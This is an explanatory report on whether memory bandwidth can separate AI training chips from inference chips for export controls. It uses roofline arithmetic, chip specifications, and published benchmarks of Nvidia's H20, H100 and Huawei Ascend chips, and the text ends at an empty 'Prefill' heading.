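# Memory bandwidth as a dividing line between training and inference chips

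## What is memory bandwidth, and what would a line on it divide?

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor reads and writes the memory attached to it. In chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), it is now several trillion bytes per second (TB/s). It matters because a processor can't multiply numbers until they arrive from memory. Training, which produces an AI model, mostly needs arithmetic, but when a finished model writes text, the arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data. Some people therefore argue that a chip with little arithmetic capacity and fast memory is good for running models but poor for training them, so a government can let a rival buy it or leave it out of a cap on AI hardware.

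That argument centres on the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia made for Chinese customers. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes it as a degraded version of Nvidia's H200, and as the best chip US firms could sell to China until the Trump administration approved H200 sales in December 2025. At least three rules about memory bandwidth are in circulation, and whether the H20 would be allowed depends on which one is used.

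### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package with several dies inside. In the package, logic dies do the arithmetic, and memory beside them holds the model and the working data, according to a comparison of Nvidia with its Chinese competitor Huawei by Epoch AI, a research institute. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory in one package.

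Four figures describe such a package. Peak compute is the most arithmetic it can do per second, in trillions of operations (TFLOPS). Memory capacity is how much data it can hold, in gigabytes, and memory bandwidth is how fast it can move that data to and from the logic. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. A designer can change one of these without changing the others. Huawei's Ascend 910C and Ascend 950PR both hold 128 GB, but the 910C has twice the memory bandwidth. The 950PR uses the same compute die as the 950DT, but its memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT's is 4 TB/s.

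People often confuse memory bandwidth with interconnect bandwidth. In an appendix, McGuire defines memory bandwidth as how much information can flow on and off the chip per second, then explains that inference needs a lot of it because several chips have to communicate. But chips communicate with each other over the interconnect, and a chip can have high memory bandwidth and low interconnect bandwidth, or the reverse.

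The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth separately. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, uses "total DRAM bandwidth" for all the traffic between a chip and its dynamic random access memory (DRAM), inside the package or outside it. "Interconnect bandwidth" covers the traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package. Under a note to the definitions, exporters must count any DRAM traffic as memory bandwidth if they do not count it as interconnect bandwidth, wherever the DRAM is located.

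The distinction matters for policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists as a possible tool a "compute cap" that would physically limit chip-to-chip networking. Such a limit would make it harder to join thousands of chips into one training cluster, but would not change each chip's memory bandwidth.

### HBM and GDDR

Most data-centre AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies placed right beside the processor. Gaming and workstation cards mostly use graphics memory (GDDR), which comes in separate packages on the circuit board. Both are DRAM and differ mainly in their wiring.

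Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. Under the HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, one stack has 2,048 data wires at up to 8 gigabits per second each, or about 2 TB/s in total. The GDDR7 standard, which JEDEC published a year earlier, allows up to 192 GB/s per memory chip. A GDDR chip has only 32 data wires, so each must carry 48 gigabits per second to reach that limit. That is six times the HBM4 rate per wire, yet the chip delivers less than a tenth of the bandwidth of an HBM4 stack. The previous generation shows a similar gap. Lynskey's teaching slides, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, calculate 768 GB/s for eight GDDR chips at 24 gigabits per second per wire, and 819 GB/s for a single HBM3 stack.

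An ordinary circuit board has no room to give GDDR many more wires. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) counts more than a thousand wires between a processor and one stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Wires that dense need an interposer, a slab (usually of silicon) with very fine copper wiring, on which the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side. The stacks have to touch the edge of the logic die, and only two of its four edges are free, since the other two carry the links that leave the package. Because edge space is limited, manufacturers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

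Stacking memory dies is expensive. Every die below the top one needs metal-filled holes to carry power and signals to the die above, and the holes take up area. Patel and colleagues report that ordinary DDR4 memory from the Korean maker SK Hynix stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 stores only 0.16. Some stacks are also lost to failed bonds between dies. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks with eight bonds will have no failures, and fewer than 90% of those with twelve. GDDR avoids both problems, so it costs less per gigabyte and has a higher manufacturing yield.

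High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now costs far more than the processor it feeds. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Logic dies made up about 13%.

A chip can have high bandwidth without HBM. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of DRAM, because Huawei cannot get enough HBM. The chip still reaches 1.6 TB/s. A rule limited to HBM would not cover it, but the bureau's "total DRAM bandwidth" counts any kind of DRAM.

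### Training, inference and the compute score

Training means computing and adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It includes the reinforcement learning that developers do after the first training run. Inference means running a model whose weights no longer change.

The term "inference chip" can mean two rather different machines, because inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it rereads the weights and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for everything earlier in the conversation. Patel and colleagues say that because of this rereading, memory speed limits most language-model inference. Huawei sells chips for both stages. It optimised the 950PR for prefill, and Epoch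 AI expects the 950DT, which has faster memory, to be used for work that needs the bandwidth, such as decode.

US export rules score compute by total processing performance (TPP). The Tom's Hardware article *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* defines TPP as peak TFLOPS multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, excluding the speed-up that chips get from skipping zeros. Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different number format. The Ascend 950, for example, does about 1,000 TFLOPS on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 on 4-bit numbers, so its score is about 8,000 either way.

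### Why anyone wants a technical line

Governments have few ways to control AI, because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are different. They are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so governments can detect them, count them and deny them to someone. But a rule about chips has to specify which ones it covers. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI, which is precise enough for a paper, but a customs officer could not apply it. They also advise governments to leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing alone, so a rule would have to define the limits of both.

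Figures from a specification sheet are attractive here because a third party can check them. Under the bureau's January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity before the exporter ships it. In an August 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) asked for a threshold that would change with the best chip China can make in quantity. It proposed four measures: TPP, performance density (TPP divided by die area), interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. The committee also wanted to hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. Any limit on a total, whether of China's computing power or of the world's AI chip production, requires deciding which chips to count.

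An exemption for inference hardware would make such limits easier to live with. Hospitals and software firms could go on using existing models while the rule slowed the development of stronger ones. The exemption makes sense only if running models is harmless, and US policy has never clearly been based on that assumption. McGuire describes the aim of the controls as hindering China's ability to "develop or run AI models at scale". On that reading, an inference exemption would abandon half of that aim.

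### Three different lines

A compute-only line restricts only chips above a certain TPP, so a chip with low compute is unrestricted whatever its memory bandwidth. The H20 could be exported under this kind of line. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the United States had banned shipments of loose HBM stacks to China but still allowed finished chips containing HBM if their compute stayed under the limit. (*High-Bandwidth Memory*, from AI Frontiers, dates the ban on loose stacks to December 2024.) McGuire puts the H200 at more than six times the H20's processing power, and the bureau places the H200 below a TPP of 21,000, so the H20 must score under 3,500. The usual threshold in recent US bills is 4,800. Under a rule like this, a manufacturer can comply by cutting compute alone, so Nvidia could keep the fast memory.

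A memory bandwidth line restricts any chip whose memory is fast enough, however little arithmetic the chip does. Two U.S. Senate bills, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* and the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), set the line at 1,400 GB/s. The H20's bandwidth is far above that, at about 4 TB/s. Tom's Hardware concluded that the limit would restrict the H20 because of its memory bandwidth, and Transformer read the bill the same way in *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

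So these two lines give opposite answers on the H20. The compute-only line would allow its sale, on the belief that fast memory is safe to sell without much computing power, while the bandwidth line would ban it, on the belief that fast memory is itself worth controlling. A call for "a line based on memory bandwidth" could therefore mean either releasing the H20 or banning it.

Where the bandwidth limit is set also matters. The SAFE Chips Act, another US bill, includes one, which Tom's Hardware reports as 4,100 GB/s in *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*. The H20 falls just under that limit, so it could still be sold.

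Most cards with GDDR memory fall below a line at 1,400 GB/s, mainly because of how many memory chips they connect. Lynskey's eight GDDR chips reach only a little over half that bandwidth, but sixteen of them would reach 1,536 GB/s and cross the line, as would two HBM3 stacks. A line based on bandwidth alone could therefore catch the graphics cards with the widest memory connections. The two Senate bills exclude products that were not designed or marketed for data centres, so gaming cards are exempt whatever their bandwidth.

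A ratio line divides peak compute by memory bandwidth. Engineers call the result machine balance, in operations per byte. A low figure suits decode, so the rule would spare chips with a low ratio as inference hardware and restrict those with a high one. Epoch AI's specifications for three current chips, all for 4-bit numbers, give these ratios:

| Chip | Peak compute (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
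|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,000 | 4 | 500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2,000 | 1.6 | 1,250 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 8 | about 1,690 |

The two Huawei chips have the same TPP, so no compute-only line can separate them. A bandwidth line at 1,400 GB/s would restrict both, and one at 4,100 GB/s would restrict neither. The ratio of compute to bandwidth does separate them, but it would restrict the 950PR, which Huawei optimised for prefill, a stage of inference. That ratio puts the 950PR near the B300, on the side meant for training chips. The H20 would again be unrestricted, since it combines reduced compute with fast memory.

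A ratio also doesn't measure size. Doubling both the logic and the memory in a package leaves the ratio unchanged, which is why the 950PR and the B300 can have similar ratios even though the B300 has nearly seven times the peak compute. A large enough chip could pass a test based only on the ratio while outperforming every chip the test was meant to restrict, so a regulator using the ratio would also need a cap on TPP.

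## Why do training and inference load a chip differently?

A workload's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves from memory. The chip's arithmetic units limit the speed if this number is above the chip's machine balance, and its memory bandwidth does if the number is below. Training usually does more than a thousand operations per byte, while decoding for a single user does one or two.

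### The roofline model

Engineers make this comparison with the roofline model, which gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a given job:

attainable speed = min(peak compute, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a curve in which attainable speed rises along a slope set by the bandwidth, then levels off at peak compute. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where the intensity of the work equals the machine balance.

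*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary processor with a peak of 1 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 50 GB/s. It must do 20 operations per byte moved from memory to reach that peak, so any job that does fewer leaves some of the arithmetic units idle. At 5 operations per byte, it could reach only 0.25 TFLOPS, a quarter of its peak.

*EfficientRollout* (2026) uses the same model to calculate the time for a decoding step, which is either the bytes moved divided by bandwidth or the operations divided by compute throughput, whichever is longer. This assumes that the chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time without either slowing the other. Real programs don't overlap the two perfectly, so a roofline calculated from a specification sheet is an upper limit on performance.

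### Training and prefill multiply large matrices

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices gives a result with n² entries, and each entry takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes per number, that makes 6n² bytes:

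arithmetic intensity = 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3

*Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) counts operations and bytes the same way in its appendix code. Because the operations grow with the cube of n and the data only with its square, multiplying large matrices takes far more operations per byte than multiplying small ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, is 8,192 numbers wide. Multiplying two square matrices of that width gives an intensity of about 2,730 operations per byte, roughly nine times the balance of Nvidia's H100.

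In a language model, one of the two matrices holds weights and the other holds the tokens being processed, and often at least one of them isn't square. With m tokens and an n × n weight matrix, the intensity is mn ÷ (n + 2m), which depends mainly on how many tokens the model can process together. For n = 8,192, the intensity is about 1 for one token, 32 for 32 tokens, and 1,365 for 2,048 tokens.

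In training, that number is large. The developer already has the whole text, so the model can predict every word at once, across many documents. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, also consists of large matrix multiplications. Prefill has the same advantage, since the whole prompt exists before the model starts. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) describe prefill as similar to training and often limited by compute.

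Compute often limits prefill, but not always. A prompt of 100 tokens, processed alone, has an arithmetic intensity of about 98, which is too low to keep an H100's compute units busy. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) found that whether compute limits prefill depends on the chip and the number format, among other things. In its case study, compute limited several of the prefill multiplications on Nvidia's older A100, but memory limited all of them on the H100.

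The n/3 formula is also a best case, because it assumes that each number crosses the memory connection only once. A chip has to cut large matrices into tiles that fit in its small on-chip memory, and it may fetch some tiles more than once. Some other training steps do very little arithmetic per byte. For large matrices, though, the margin is wide enough that the multiplications stay compute-bound.

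### Decode rereads the weights for every token

In decode, each conversation contributes only one token per step, because a model can't choose its 501st token until it has chosen the 500th. Servers reread the weights less often by processing many conversations together, so that they share each reading. The number of conversations processed together is the batch size, B.

For each weight, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per conversation, or 2B operations for a batch of B conversations. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity of the weight reads is 2B ÷ 2 = B operations per byte. This is the formula from the previous section, with B tokens and a weight matrix whose dimensions are much larger than B.

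An H100 serving one conversation performs one operation per byte read from memory, which limits it to 3.35 of its 989 TFLOPS, or about 0.3%. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts single-token decode at one to two operations per byte. 8-bit weights would give the upper figure, since each byte then holds a whole weight.

At 16 bits, a chip's machine balance is therefore the number of conversations it must decode together before arithmetic, rather than reading weights, limits its speed. Switching to 8-bit numbers usually leaves that number unchanged. The intensity doubles because each byte holds twice as many weights, but the chip's peak compute also doubles, and so does its balance.

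Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to reach the same intensity. These models divide many of their weights into groups called experts and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer, according to Ma and Patterson. If each token uses eight experts, a batch of 256 conversations gives each expert eight tokens on average. The intensity for the experts' weights is then about 8, compared with 256 if every token used every weight.

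### Machine balance, chip by chip

Nvidia lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits for both the H100 and the H200, but this figure includes sparsity, the speed-up from skipping zeros. The dense figure is half as large, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives it as 989. Using the figure with sparsity by mistake would double the machine balance. For the A100, Nvidia (2021) lists both figures, 312 dense and 624 with sparsity.

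All compute figures in the table are for dense 16-bit operations. The figures for the two gaming cards come from Nvidia's description of its RTX Blackwell design. Those for the L4 and L40, two data-centre cards with GDDR memory, come from Nvidia's description of the earlier Ada design. The commonly quoted figures for the H20 are 4 TB/s and 148 TFLOPS, and the latter fits McGuire's statement that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

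| Chip | Memory | Dense 16-bit compute (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | GDDR | 121 | 300 | 403 |
| H100 SXM | HBM | 989 | 3,350 | 295 |
| L40 | GDDR | 181 | 864 | 209 |
| H200 SXM | HBM | 989 | 4,800 | 206 |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR | 165 | 1,008 | 164 |
| A100 SXM, 80 GB | HBM | 312 | 2,039 | 153 |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR | 209.5 | 1,792 | 117 |
| H20 | HBM | 148 | 4,000 | 37 |

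GDDR cards have about the same ratio of compute to memory bandwidth as the chips that companies buy for training, because they have both slower memory and less compute than data-centre chips. The RTX 4090's ratio is within 7% of the A100's, and the L40's is almost equal to the H200's. The H20 is the only exception. Its ratio is much lower because it does slightly less 16-bit arithmetic than the RTX 4090, a gaming card, but has about four times the bandwidth.

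Nvidia presents the L4 as a low-power card for AI inference, video and graphics, but it has the highest balance in the table. A threshold based on that ratio would therefore restrict the L4 before the H100.

The gaming cards' position depends partly on which of Nvidia's figures we use. When a card multiplies 16-bit numbers, it can keep the running total at 32 bits, which is more accurate, or at 16 bits. The table uses the 32-bit option. With 16-bit totals, both gaming cards calculate twice as fast, so their balances rise to about 328 and 234, further from the H20's.

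Over the long run, chips' compute has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit compute of Nvidia's chips grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that for 16-bit arithmetic, which matters more to AI, compute per unit of bandwidth rose by about 30% a year in Nvidia's top chips from 2007 to 2025. Part of that rise came from one-off changes such as tensor cores, the units for matrix arithmetic that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

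The balance has changed less regularly in recent chips. It nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100, then fell with the H200, which has the same compute and faster memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite 4,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits for the B300, which implies about 2,250 at 16 bits and a 16-bit balance of about 280, slightly below the H100's. The B300's 4-bit balance is six times as high because Nvidia put extra effort into 4-bit arithmetic, so a rule based on this ratio would have to specify the number format.

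A chip with a low balance can still train models. By the n/3 formula, matrices about 111 numbers wide are enough to keep an H20's arithmetic units busy, and real training uses far larger ones, so the H20 would spend little of a training run waiting for its memory. But it would calculate at only about 15% of the H100's speed. A developer would need six or seven H20s to match each H100, and more if the extra communication between chips slowed them down.

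### A worked example: when does the H100 overtake?

A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits has 70 GB of weights, and each decode step reads all of them. An H20, at 4,000 GB/s, can do this at most 57 times a second, and an H100 at most 48 times. For a single user, each step produces one token, so the H20 is about 19% faster even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's compute.

Every conversation added to the batch costs another 140 billion operations per step, two for each weight. At 8 bits, the H20 can do 296 trillion operations a second and the H100 1,979 trillion. The roofline model then gives these upper limits, ignoring the KV cache for now:

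| Conversations in the batch | H20 (tokens per second) | H100 (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 914 | 766 |
| 37 | 2,114 | 1,771 |
| 44 | 2,114 | 2,106 |
| 128 | 2,114 | 6,126 |
| 295 | 2,114 | 14,118 |

The H20 can serve up to 37 conversations at once without slowing down, because it finishes their arithmetic in the time it takes to load the weights. Beyond that, its arithmetic units are full and its total output stops rising. The H100 matches the H20's output at 44 conversations and exceeds it from 45. The H100's output stops rising at about 295 conversations, where it produces 6.7 times as many tokens as the H20.

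With 295 conversations, each H100 user could still get replies at 48 tokens a second, while each H20 user would get about seven. An operator can avoid such slow replies by keeping H20 batches small and buying more H20s. Ma and Patterson note that offline inference, where nobody is waiting for a reply, doesn't need low latency, so an operator can use very large batches. In this example, such batches heavily favour the H100.

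### The KV cache

So far the example has covered only the weights, which all the conversations share. Each conversation also has its own KV cache, so *RooflineBench* (2026) estimates the memory traffic for each decoded token as the size of the weights plus the active cache.

For every token in the conversation so far, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values. The size of the cache is:

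2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, this cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens therefore needs about 10.5 GB, and with seven such conversations the chip reads more cache than weights at each step.

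A larger batch doesn't raise the intensity of reading the cache. Each added conversation can use the weights the chip has already fetched, but it needs its own cache. Doubling the number of conversations therefore doubles both the arithmetic on caches and the bytes read, so the intensity stays the same. In the simplest design, each stored 16-bit number takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. In Llama 3.1 70B, eight parts of the attention calculation share each key and value, which raises the intensity to about 8. That is still well below the H20's balance of 37, so reading the cache is limited by memory bandwidth on every chip in the table. Some newer designs shrink the cache much further than this sharing does.

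This changes the comparison between the H20 and the H100. Suppose each chip first works through the weights and then reads the caches, both at full speed, and suppose the operator uses enough chips to hold everything and loses no time on communication between them. The batch size at which the H100 overtakes then depends on the length of the conversations:

| Tokens per conversation | KV cache per conversation (GB) | H100 is ahead from a batch of |
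|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 48 |
| 8,000 | 2.6 | 61 |
| 16,000 | 5.2 | 96 |
| 24,000 | 7.9 | 229 |
| 32,000 | 10.5 | never |

At 32,000 tokens, each added conversation takes the H20 at most 0.47 milliseconds longer than the H100 in arithmetic, but 0.51 milliseconds less in reading the cache, because the H20's memory is faster. The H20 stays faster at every batch size, although its lead becomes small at large batches. This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the operator stored the cache at 8 bits, halving its size, the H100 would again be faster from 96 conversations upward.

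Memory capacity also limits the batch. An H100 has 80 GB, so after loading 70 GB of weights it can't fit even one 32,000-token conversation with a 16-bit cache. Eight H100s together would have 570 GB left, enough for 54 such conversations. At 24,000 tokens each, they could hold 72 conversations, far fewer than the 229 they would need to overtake eight H20s.

So a chip like the H20 has the greatest advantage in long conversations and small batches. Ma and Patterson point out that reasoning models, which write long chains of "thoughts" before they answer, strain memory in this way. The H100's extra compute is more useful for a service that gives short answers to thousands of people at once.

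### What do measurements show?

The roofline model assumes a perfect program. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) measured real ones by running four small language models, with between 1.3 and 13 billion weights, on an H100. For the detailed measurements, each request had 161 tokens of prompt and 338 tokens of output, the averages in a set of real chatbot conversations. At the largest batches that fitted in memory, decode took at least 95% of the total time for all four models.

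Larger batches helped much less than perfect sharing would suggest. With OPT-2.7B, for example, the server produced 225 tokens a second for a single request and 7,607 at a batch size of 256, which is 34 times the output for 256 times the requests. Recasens and colleagues found that output levelled off because the chip ran out of memory bandwidth while reading the KV cache, not because it ran out of arithmetic capacity, as many engineers had assumed.

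Measurements of the attention step, which reads the cache, match the theory closely. In OPT-1.3B, the smallest model, increasing the batch from one request to 512 raised memory traffic in this step from 0.26 to 1.51 TB/s, about 93% of what the chip could deliver. The arithmetic rate rose in nearly the same proportion, so the intensity only went from 0.61 to 0.64 operations per byte. Even at the largest batch, the arithmetic rate was below 4% of the chip's limit for ordinary 32-bit calculations. In every model, the arithmetic units spent more than half of their cycles in this step waiting for data. Attention's share of decode time grew from about 5% to over 40%.

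Recasens and colleagues also report that the matrix multiplications, which do benefit from batching, stayed memory-bound at every batch size. That result may not carry over to other H100s. Their card had 64 GB of an older kind of HBM, with a maximum bandwidth of 1.63 TB/s, about half that of the standard H100. If its 16-bit compute matched the standard card's, its machine balance was about 600, so it would have needed twice the standard card's batch size to become compute-bound.

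Memory bandwidth explained only part of the idle time. Averaged over decode, the chip used 48% of its read bandwidth with OPT-1.3B and 77% with Llama-2-13B, the largest model. With the small model and a large batch, the chip sat idle for up to 30% of the time while the server's main processor prepared the next step. Running two copies of OPT-1.3B side by side let one work while the other waited, which raised output by about 35% at a batch size of 96. An operator with better software can therefore use some of the compute that decode leaves idle, without changing the chip.

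The contrast between prefill and decode was also less sharp than in theory. During prefill, an average of 25–30% of the chip's slots for groups of threads held work, which is one measure of activity. During decode, the average was 10–13% for three of the models, but for OPT-2.7B the two stages were about equal, at 30% and 31%. This measure is not the same as the share of peak compute, and the prompts were short, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a large training run uses a chip.

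*SLIM* (2026) likewise finds that the arithmetic intensity of decode attention stays nearly constant as batches or contexts grow. It predicts the same for conventional models in general, because their structure fixes the ratio of computation to data moved. It uses the same batch-size tool as Recasens and colleagues and also tests OPT models, so it is more a continuation of their work than an independent check.

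Reinforcement learning puts both kinds of load in one training run. The model first writes attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the developer then uses the scored attempts to adjust the weights. According to *EfficientRollout*, the weight updates can run in parallel and make better use of the chip's compute, while the model has to write the rollouts token by token, as in ordinary decode. A chip that suits decode therefore also suits the rollout stage of training.

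## What can the Nvidia H20 do?

Nvidia built the H20 to comply with a US export rule that limited a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. When serving a single user, the H20 generates text almost as fast as much stronger chips. It falls well behind them when serving many users at once or processing long prompts. A buyer with enough H20s can also use them to train large models.

### The October 2023 rule

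The first US controls on AI chips, from October 2022, limited interconnect speed as well as compute. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* reports that Chinese companies trained models on the H800 without significant problems. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the new rule dropped the interconnect limit. The rule instead used three criteria: TPP, performance density, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

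The bureau added performance density (TPP per square millimetre of die) so that buyers couldn't get around the TPP limit by combining many small chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The rule covered a data-centre chip that met any one of these four combinations:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
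| 4,800 or more | any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H20 does 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the H20 also needed a density below 3.2, which requires a die larger than 740 mm² (2,368 ÷ 3.2). Nvidia used a cut-down version of the large die it already made for the H100.

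The bureau said it wanted to catch chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", in a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication. None of its thresholds concerned memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 more memory than the H100, and faster memory, without adding a point to its score:

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense 16-bit compute (TFLOPS) | TPP |
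|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB HBM3 | 4.0 | 148 | 2,368 |
| H20, larger version | 141 GB | about 4.8 | 148 | 2,368 |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 | 989 | 15,824 |
| H200 SXM | 141 GB HBM3E | 4.8 | 989 | 15,824 |

The 141 GB H20 has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the H200, but 15% of its compute. The table's bandwidth figure of 4.8 TB/s is calculated from LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), which lists the B300's 8 TB/s as 1.67 times the bandwidth of the 141 GB H20. At that speed, the 141 GB version would exceed the SAFE Chips Act's limit of 4.1 TB/s, unlike the original H20.

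The H20 also has the same 900 GB/s of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in the same server, as the H100, and it draws 400 watts compared with the H100's 700. The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 in both 16-bit and 8-bit dense arithmetic. Tom's Hardware gives a 16-bit ratio of only 3.3 because it lists the H100 at 495 TFLOPS instead of the correct dense figure of 989.

### Where the 20% claim comes from

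People who call the H20 a better inference chip than the H100 usually rely on one article. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. They published this on 9 November 2023, when Nvidia had only product samples and mass production was up to a month away, so the figure was much more likely calculated from specifications than measured in a benchmark. It is also close to the 19% lead that the roofline model gives the H20 for a single user.

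By April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, was presenting the forecast as fact. It stated that the H20 "is already 20% faster" than the H100 at inference, citing only the 2023 article and giving no batch size. In the worked example with a 70-billion-weight model and short conversations, the H20's lead disappeared at 45 conversations, so a single percentage for "inference" can't be right.

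### Decoding for one user

Published measurements support the idea behind the claim, at least for small batches. LMSYS, a group that publishes work on serving language models, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights. Eight H20s with 141 GB of memory each, working on a single conversation, produced up to 271 tokens a second. The best reported figure for the B300 was 383.7 tokens a second, 42% more.

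The B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak compute for this job, counting 4-bit arithmetic on the B300 and 8-bit on the H20, which has no 4-bit units. Almost none of that advantage showed up in the result. The performance gap was even smaller than the gap in memory bandwidth, probably because of software. LMSYS had tuned its programs specifically for the H20, so the comparison may favor that chip. The 271 tokens a second was also the highest of four results at different input lengths, and the lowest was 183.

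Much of the speed came from speculative decoding, in which a small helper model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Checking several tokens takes more arithmetic but reads the weights only once, so it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. LMSYS improved this technique in a two-server version of the system, which cut the time per token by about three quarters.

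Memory capacity also helps the H20. According to *Hy3 preview*, vLLM's guide to running a model from the Chinese company Tencent, eight 141 GB H20s can hold the model's 16-bit weights and KV cache. Eight 80 GB H100s don't have enough memory, so their owner would have to split the model across several servers.

### Decoding for many users

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs large H20 clusters, and its engineers have published the most useful figures for busy servers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, served the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the 96 GB version, using the open-source program SGLang. Every prompt was 4,096 tokens long, and 16 H20s shared the decoding. Dividing each chip's output by its number of conversations gives the speed for each user:

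| Conversations per H20 | Tokens per second per H20 | Tokens per second per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 12 | 423 | 35 |
| 32 | 675 | 21 |
| 48 | 714 | 15 |

Increasing the number of conversations by 50%, from 32 to 48, raised output by only 6%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the H20 becomes compute-bound at large batches, and their experiments with speculative decoding support this. Guessing further ahead raised output by 21% with one conversation per chip but cut it by 18% with 32, because the chip no longer had idle arithmetic units to check the extra guesses.

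The headline result, 5,700 output tokens a second for a server with eight H20s, matches the row with 48 conversations. Each of those users gets about 15 tokens a second, in the slowest of Ant's three service levels. Zhang and colleagues write that the H20 can't meet the promised response times at batches of 64 or 128.

The closest published comparison for the H100 is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which reports 22,300 output tokens a second from a server with eight H100s. That is 3.9 times as many as Ant's server produced with eight H20s. On these figures, the H20 is much slower than the H100 at decoding under heavy load, even though the H20 has faster memory.

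The two tests differed in ways that affect the size of the gap. The H100 test used 2,000-token prompts, about half as long as Ant's, and a cluster of 96 chips. Software also affects the results. In the later tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LMSYS more than doubled each H20's output through software changes alone, from 320 to 703 tokens a second at 32 conversations per chip. Prompt length alone can't explain a gap of 3.9 times, but the gap could easily have been three or five times with different engineers.

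### Prefill

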